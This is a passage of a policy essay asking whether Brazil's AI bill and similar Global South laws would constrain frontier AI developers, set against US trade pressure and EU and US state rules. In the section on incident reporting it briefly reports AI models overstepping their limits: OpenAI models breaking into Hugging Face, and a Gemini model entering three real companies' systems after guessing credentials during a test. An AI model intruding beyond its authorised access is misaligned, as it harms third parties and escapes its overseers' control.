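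For frontier developers, large numbers of users do not yet mean large revenues. Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, making it one of OpenAI's biggest markets. OpenAI's cheaper Indian plan costs 399 rupees a month, less than $5. If one Indian user in twenty paid for it all year, OpenAI would earn about $250 million, or half a percent of its annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Business customers would add to this. But developers pay for the computing power that free users consume, so leaving a country would also save them money.

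But current revenue understates the market's value. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of the same plan, which makes sense only if it expects to earn more from them later. OpenAI has also ranked Brazil among its top three countries by weekly users. A developer that left either country would lose those users to its competitors. A government therefore has more bargaining power when it acts against one developer at a time than when it imposes the same expensive duty on all of them, since they could refuse together.

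A block harms local users as well as the company. Brazilians lost access to X during the October 2024 municipal election campaign, and the threatened fine for using a VPN was more than many of them earn in a year. The damage is much greater when shops and clinics depend on the service. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016, and a higher court lifted each block within about a day. *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a statement by civil society groups published by the Press Council of South Africa, supported Nigeria's regulator and described Meta's threat to leave as a use of its market dominance against oversight.

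Chatbots are easier to replace than WhatsApp, so a government that blocks one faces less public anger. When Indonesia blocked Grok, people there could still use ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. Particular models may become harder to replace as banks, hospitals and public offices build their own assistants on them.

### Tariffs and trade deals

American companies can also ask their own government for help. In July 2025, the US began investigating Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The investigation ended a year later with a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The grounds included digital trade, ethanol, deforestation and corruption. In the announcement, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). The digital complaint was mainly about orders to remove content and about Pix,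 Brazil's public payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders*.

The US government was therefore retaliating partly against enforcement, including orders like those X had disobeyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices* reports that some American stakeholders think Brazilian courts exceed their jurisdiction when they order companies to remove content hosted abroad. An order to suspend ChatGPT could lead to a similar complaint.

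Brazil exported about $40 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. The tariff has long lists of exemptions, but if it applied to only a tenth of those exports, the duties would come to $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times the maximum fine in the AI bill. American importers pay the duties, but Brazilian exporters lose sales.

Trade deals can restrict regulation before any dispute begins. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised the United States that it would not make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. It also promised not to demand source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A frontier developer could argue that its safety test results are proprietary knowledge. But Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing, so such an agreement does not necessarily stop a government from acting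 when the harm is obvious and the public is angry.

Brazil's digital competition bill is a better test of how far American pressure works. The executive's bill would let the competition authority, Cade, impose special obligations on the largest platforms, and Washington considers it a trade barrier (Ribeiro, 2026, *House to vote on Big Tech rules*). The government paused the bill in August 2026 because of tariff threats, opposition tactics and industry lobbying (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure*). New criteria also reduced the number of companies it would cover (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers*).

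The Chamber of Deputies nonetheless passed the bill on 3 December and sent it to the Senate. Deputies rejected amendments to give Congress the final decision on which companies to designate, or to let Cade designate a company only after a final conviction for breaking competition law, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill could cover Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026)).

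American pressure probably helped to delay and narrow the competition bill, but the Chamber still passed it after the tariff took effect. The AI bill may be harder to pass because the government wrote and pushed for the competition bill, whereas the AI bill came from the Senate and its rapporteur in the Chamber wants lighter duties. Cade has not yet had to use its new powers against an American company, and the tariff gives Brazil's government a reason to hope that Cade uses them sparingly.

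## What the laws would add to rules developers already follow

Even a well-enforced law adds no constraint if it requires only what frontier developers already do. The most useful rules for comparison are the EU's, which cover the same subjects as Brazil's bill, and those of California and New York, where most leading American developers have their headquarters or large offices.

### What developers already owe

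In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose models how to meet the AI Act's duties. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Those who sign it promise to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect their models from theft, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

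About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral accepted the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code's stated aim, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, is to help companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

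The Act binds developers that sell in the EU whether or not they signed the Code of Practice. However, the Commission can't enforce the rules until 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Brazil's bill would probably not cover those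 models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. In both states the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about a ninth of the likely Brazilian maximum. Low fines alone therefore don't make Brazil's bill ineffective, though California can more easily take the companies it regulates to court.

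### Brazil's duties beside the existing ones

The table compares the duties in Gomes's text that matter most to frontier developers with the duties that companies such as OpenAI and Google already have elsewhere.

| Brazil's duty | Closest existing rule | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the system's level of risk | Risk assessments under the AI Act and the two state laws | No, except for less capable models |
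| Describe the model and write clear technical documentation | The AI Act's technical file and its duty to inform firms that build on the model | No |
| Document tests and foreseeable risks | Model reports under the EU code; published summaries in California | No |
| Document the risks that remain | The EU code asks developers to justify the remaining risk | No |
| Use only lawfully collected data, including under the copyright section | The GDPR; an EU copyright policy that respects owners' objections | Yes, because of the payment rule |
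| Publish a summary of training data | The same duty in the AI Act | No, unless Brazil asks for more detail |
| Design the system to use less energy | The AI Act requires only a record of energy use | Yes, but vague |
| Cooperate with firms that build on the model | The AI Act requires information, not continuing help | Slightly |
| Mark AI-generated content | The same duty in the AI Act | No |
| Report serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office and California, and to New York from January | Only in who receives the report |

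A developer could meet most of these requirements by translating documents it already has and sending them to the ANPD. More of the requirements could be new to DeepSeek, which has not signed the EU code and may earn too little for the main duties in California and New York to apply. But DeepSeek is also one of the companies Brazil would find it hardest to obtain anything from.

Developers may have to disclose more in the training-data summary once Brazil writes the detailed rules. Under the EU's template, they list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. Article 62 of the Brazilian text requires them to report the protected works they used, subject to trade-secret protection. If the detailed rules required a list of individual books or songs, developers would have to disclose much more than they do now.

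### Payment for training on protected works

Article 65 of Brazil's bill contains its clearest new requirement. Any company that uses copyrighted works to train or develop an AI system must pay the owners, whatever the system's risk tier. Owners could negotiate individually or through a collecting society, as musicians do for radio play, and could choose to charge nothing. Article 64 lets them forbid the use altogether, and a developer that removes a work after training can still owe damages.

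The bill's text is unclear about whether a developer must get consent before using protected works. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes the bill as requiring both consent and payment. It compares this with EU law, which lets companies mine protected works unless the owner objects, and with the more permissive rules in Japan and the United States.

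The bill requires payment to be reasonable and proportionate, and to take account of the company's size and how far the AI's output competes with the original works, but it sets no price. A developer that earned $1 billion a year in Brazil and agreed to pay 1% of it to rights holders would owe $10 million every year, slightly more than the bill's likely maximum fine. Payments can be much larger. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle American authors' claims that it had used pirated copies.

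The bill requires payment only to copyright owners who live in Brazil or in countries that would pay Brazilians on equivalent terms. A novelist in Chicago, for example, could not claim unless the United States adopted a similar right. This reciprocity rule greatly reduces the cost to frontier developers, because much of their training data comes from countries without such a right. It also gives other governments a reason to copy Brazil, since their authors would then qualify for Brazilian payments. The rule may face a legal challenge, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally requires members to treat foreign authors like their own. Brazil could answer that payment for AI training is a new kind of right that the treaty doesn't cover.

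Article 63 exempts research bodies, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions. They must have lawful access to the works, use no more than they need, have no commercial purpose and not compete with the normal sale of the works. The University of São Paulo could train a Portuguese model for research without paying. An AI company could not avoid payment by having a non-profit it controls collect the data, because the exemption does not cover such non-profits.

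A coalition that includes the Brazilian software association ABES and agribusiness groups wants Congress to adopt the EU's opt-out model or drop the copyright provisions. It argues that if training is cheaper and legally safer abroad, companies will train there and sell the finished product in Brazil, and the country's planned data centres will be used less. The government's AI plan provides R$23 billion for purposes including computing infrastructure and models in Portuguese.

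Creators, whose leaders include the singer Marisa Monte, reply that without enforceable payment, AI companies will profit from their work and give nothing back. Sérgio Branco, who co-founded a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, takes a middle position. In August 2026 he told Congress's advisory council on the media that openness about training data serves the public as well as rights holders, but that the rules should not discourage Brazilian developers (Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026)).

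The industry's warning is plausible for Brazilian developers, but frontier developers already train their models abroad. If the payment duty applied only to training in Brazil, it would burden local start-ups and exempt OpenAI, which is the opposite of what the musicians want. Creators and Brazilian developers therefore share an interest in a duty that depends on where a company sells its system.

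### A model trained entirely outside Brazil

A country's copyright law normally governs only copying that happens there. In a British case against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stability's model itself was not an infringing copy. A developer that trained its model in Texas would make a similar argument in a Brazilian court.

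The AI Act's preamble addresses this problem by stating that developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained the models. Brazil's bill has no such statement, but rights holders could use two of its provisions. Article 30 requires developers to comply with the copyright section before they commercially release a system with systemic risk. That condition applies to the release, which happens in Brazil, rather than to the copying. Article 62 defines "development" to include a system's application as well as its training, so a newspaper could argue that a chatbot which retrieves its articles to answer a Brazilian user is using them in Brazil.

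The argument about retrieval seems sound, but it covers only works the system uses while it operates. The argument about release covers training but depends on the disputed definition of systemic risk. A court might also hesitate to turn a duty to handle data lawfully into a worldwide royalty. Rights holders could at least collect in the United States more easily than the ANPD could, because they would be claiming damages rather than a fine.

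The Chamber may remove the bill's copyright provisions. *Indicação 76/2026*, a July 2026 paper by the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB Nacional, discusses the possible deletion of the whole section. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the payment duty was still in the bill in early November. If the duty survives and a court applies it to training abroad, it would be a real additional constraint, but it would mostly cost developers money and would not make their models safer.

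### Why overlapping laws might still matter

A law that duplicates the EU's could become important if the EU's law weakened. The EU AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The November open letter that Uuk describes objects that the EU's most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations, and calls for the means to verify figures such as computing use and test results.

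But the ANPD would be a weak substitute, because it has fewer specialists and may lack the power to audit models. If American pressure had made the EU retreat, Brazil would probably face the same pressure. California and New York would also still require much of the safety information, so the Brazilian duty would matter most if those state laws disappeared too.

Local-language testing would add more to safety, because it could find failures that European regulators have little reason to look for. None of the tiered texts is known to require it. Brazil's ANPD might add such tests through detailed rules, but developers already have good commercial reason to test in Portuguese. Speakers of smaller languages would gain more, but many live in countries with no AI law.

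Incident reports are the most useful of the overlapping duties, because a report to California does not necessarily reach the country where the damage occurred. Even the EU has had trouble getting this information. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials it took to be part of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If one of those companies had been Brazilian, a duty to notify Brazil could have helped the country contain the damage. The developer would first have to notice the intrusion and work out which country it affected. Brazil's reporting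 duty would also have to cover accidents during testing, and it is uncertain whether it would.

Brazil's bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their cases in ordinary courts. The American state laws SB 53 and RAISE leave enforcement against unsafe developers to public authorities, and victims cannot sue for damages under them. The bill's benefit is smaller than it looks, since anyone can already sue under existing law, as the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo did in 2025 over OpenAI's use of its articles. A foreign developer would also try to blame the local company that deployed its model, and that company is easier to sue.

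Finally, many countries together could make a demand that a developer would refuse from one. Losing Chile might matter little to a developer, but losing Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria together would mean losing hundreds of millions of users. This works only if the countries all ask for the same thing and the EU doesn't already require it. If they ask for the file the EU requires, the developer just sends each of them a copy. If each asks for something different, the paperwork grows but no single demand gets stronger, and large developers can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. So far the texts differ on which companies they cover, who must report and to whom.

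### Are the laws symbolic?

These objections support a harsher conclusion, that the laws are symbolic and copy the EU's form with little effect on what frontier developers do. Brazil's duties on general-purpose models mostly repeat existing ones, and the Chilean and Peruvian texts require even less of frontier developers. A government could still pass any of these texts and announce that it had regulated AI.

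Defenders can reply that the laws mainly concern local deployers and public bodies, and should be judged by their effect on them. Under Articles 22 to 24 of Brazil's text, a city government that used a high-risk system to allocate welfare would have to record who used it, in which case and for what purpose. It would also have to publish its preliminary assessment and give citizens an explanation and a human review of important decisions. If an impact assessment found risks that the city could not remove or substantially reduce, the city would have to stop using the system. Private companies that run public services would have the same duties.

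Those rules could change many decisions in Brazil even if they had no effect on US developers. They also avoid most problems of jurisdiction, because the city is in Brazil and its officials answer to Brazilian courts. The press can also report what those officials do.

This reply is convincing for the tiers, but not for Brazil's section on general-purpose models. That section is aimed at the companies that build the models, so it is fair to ask whether it would change their conduct. The bill is not entirely symbolic, though. Companies have fought the copyright provisions and the rules on social media feeds, and they do not usually lobby hard against rules they expect to have no effect on them.

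Local enforcement can also be symbolic. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervising AI systems, according to 高. A Brazilian city with no technical staff could copy an impact assessment from its software supplier and publish it unread. To judge whether the tiers work, researchers would have to count the systems that public bodies withdrew or changed and the decisions that human reviewers reversed.

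### Other routes to influence

A government can use its own purchases to influence frontier developers without passing a tiered law. A health ministry that buys access to a model can require test results in Portuguese, notice of security incidents and a right to end the contract if the developer withholds either. Jurisdiction would matter much less because the developer would have agreed to these duties by contract. Brazil's bill makes only light use of this power. It requires public bodies that buy high-risk systems to secure access to data and a minimum of common technical standards. No purchase by a Global South government is known to have changed how a developer trains or releases a frontier model. Ministries often buy through cloud companies on standard terms, and many want a low price more than a safety report.

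AI safety institutes have produced better results on testing. The international network's joint exercise in ten languages found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, which a regulator could hardly have learned from a developer's paperwork. India obtained a promise on the same subject without a law when several frontier developers committed to better tests of their models across languages and cultures at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. An institute can publish a failure and embarrass the developer, but it can't make the developer fix it. A country with a small budget would probably influence model safety more by having a few researchers join such exercises than by adding new documentation duties.

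The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, gives these countries a forum that the United States cannot block. In a non-binding statement at their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, its leaders called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and supported fair payment for the use of protected works, much as Brazil's bill does. BRICS is the only group of its kind that includes the home government of a frontier developer, since DeepSeek is Chinese, but it has no agreed safety tests or incident-reporting system.

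In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every government can take part in the dialogue, including those with no AI industry or regulator. The panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect a model or order a developer to do anything.

A stronger international body may follow. Finland and Norway lead a proposal for one that would monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU supports the idea, while the US government opposes international regulation. The developers may be more willing than their government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, as Soares reports. An agreement to slow development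 would constrain developers far more than anything in Brazil's bill, but it would need support from the US and Chinese governments. Governments in the Global South could press for a seat on the monitoring body and for incident reports to every affected country, which most of them could not obtain through their own laws.
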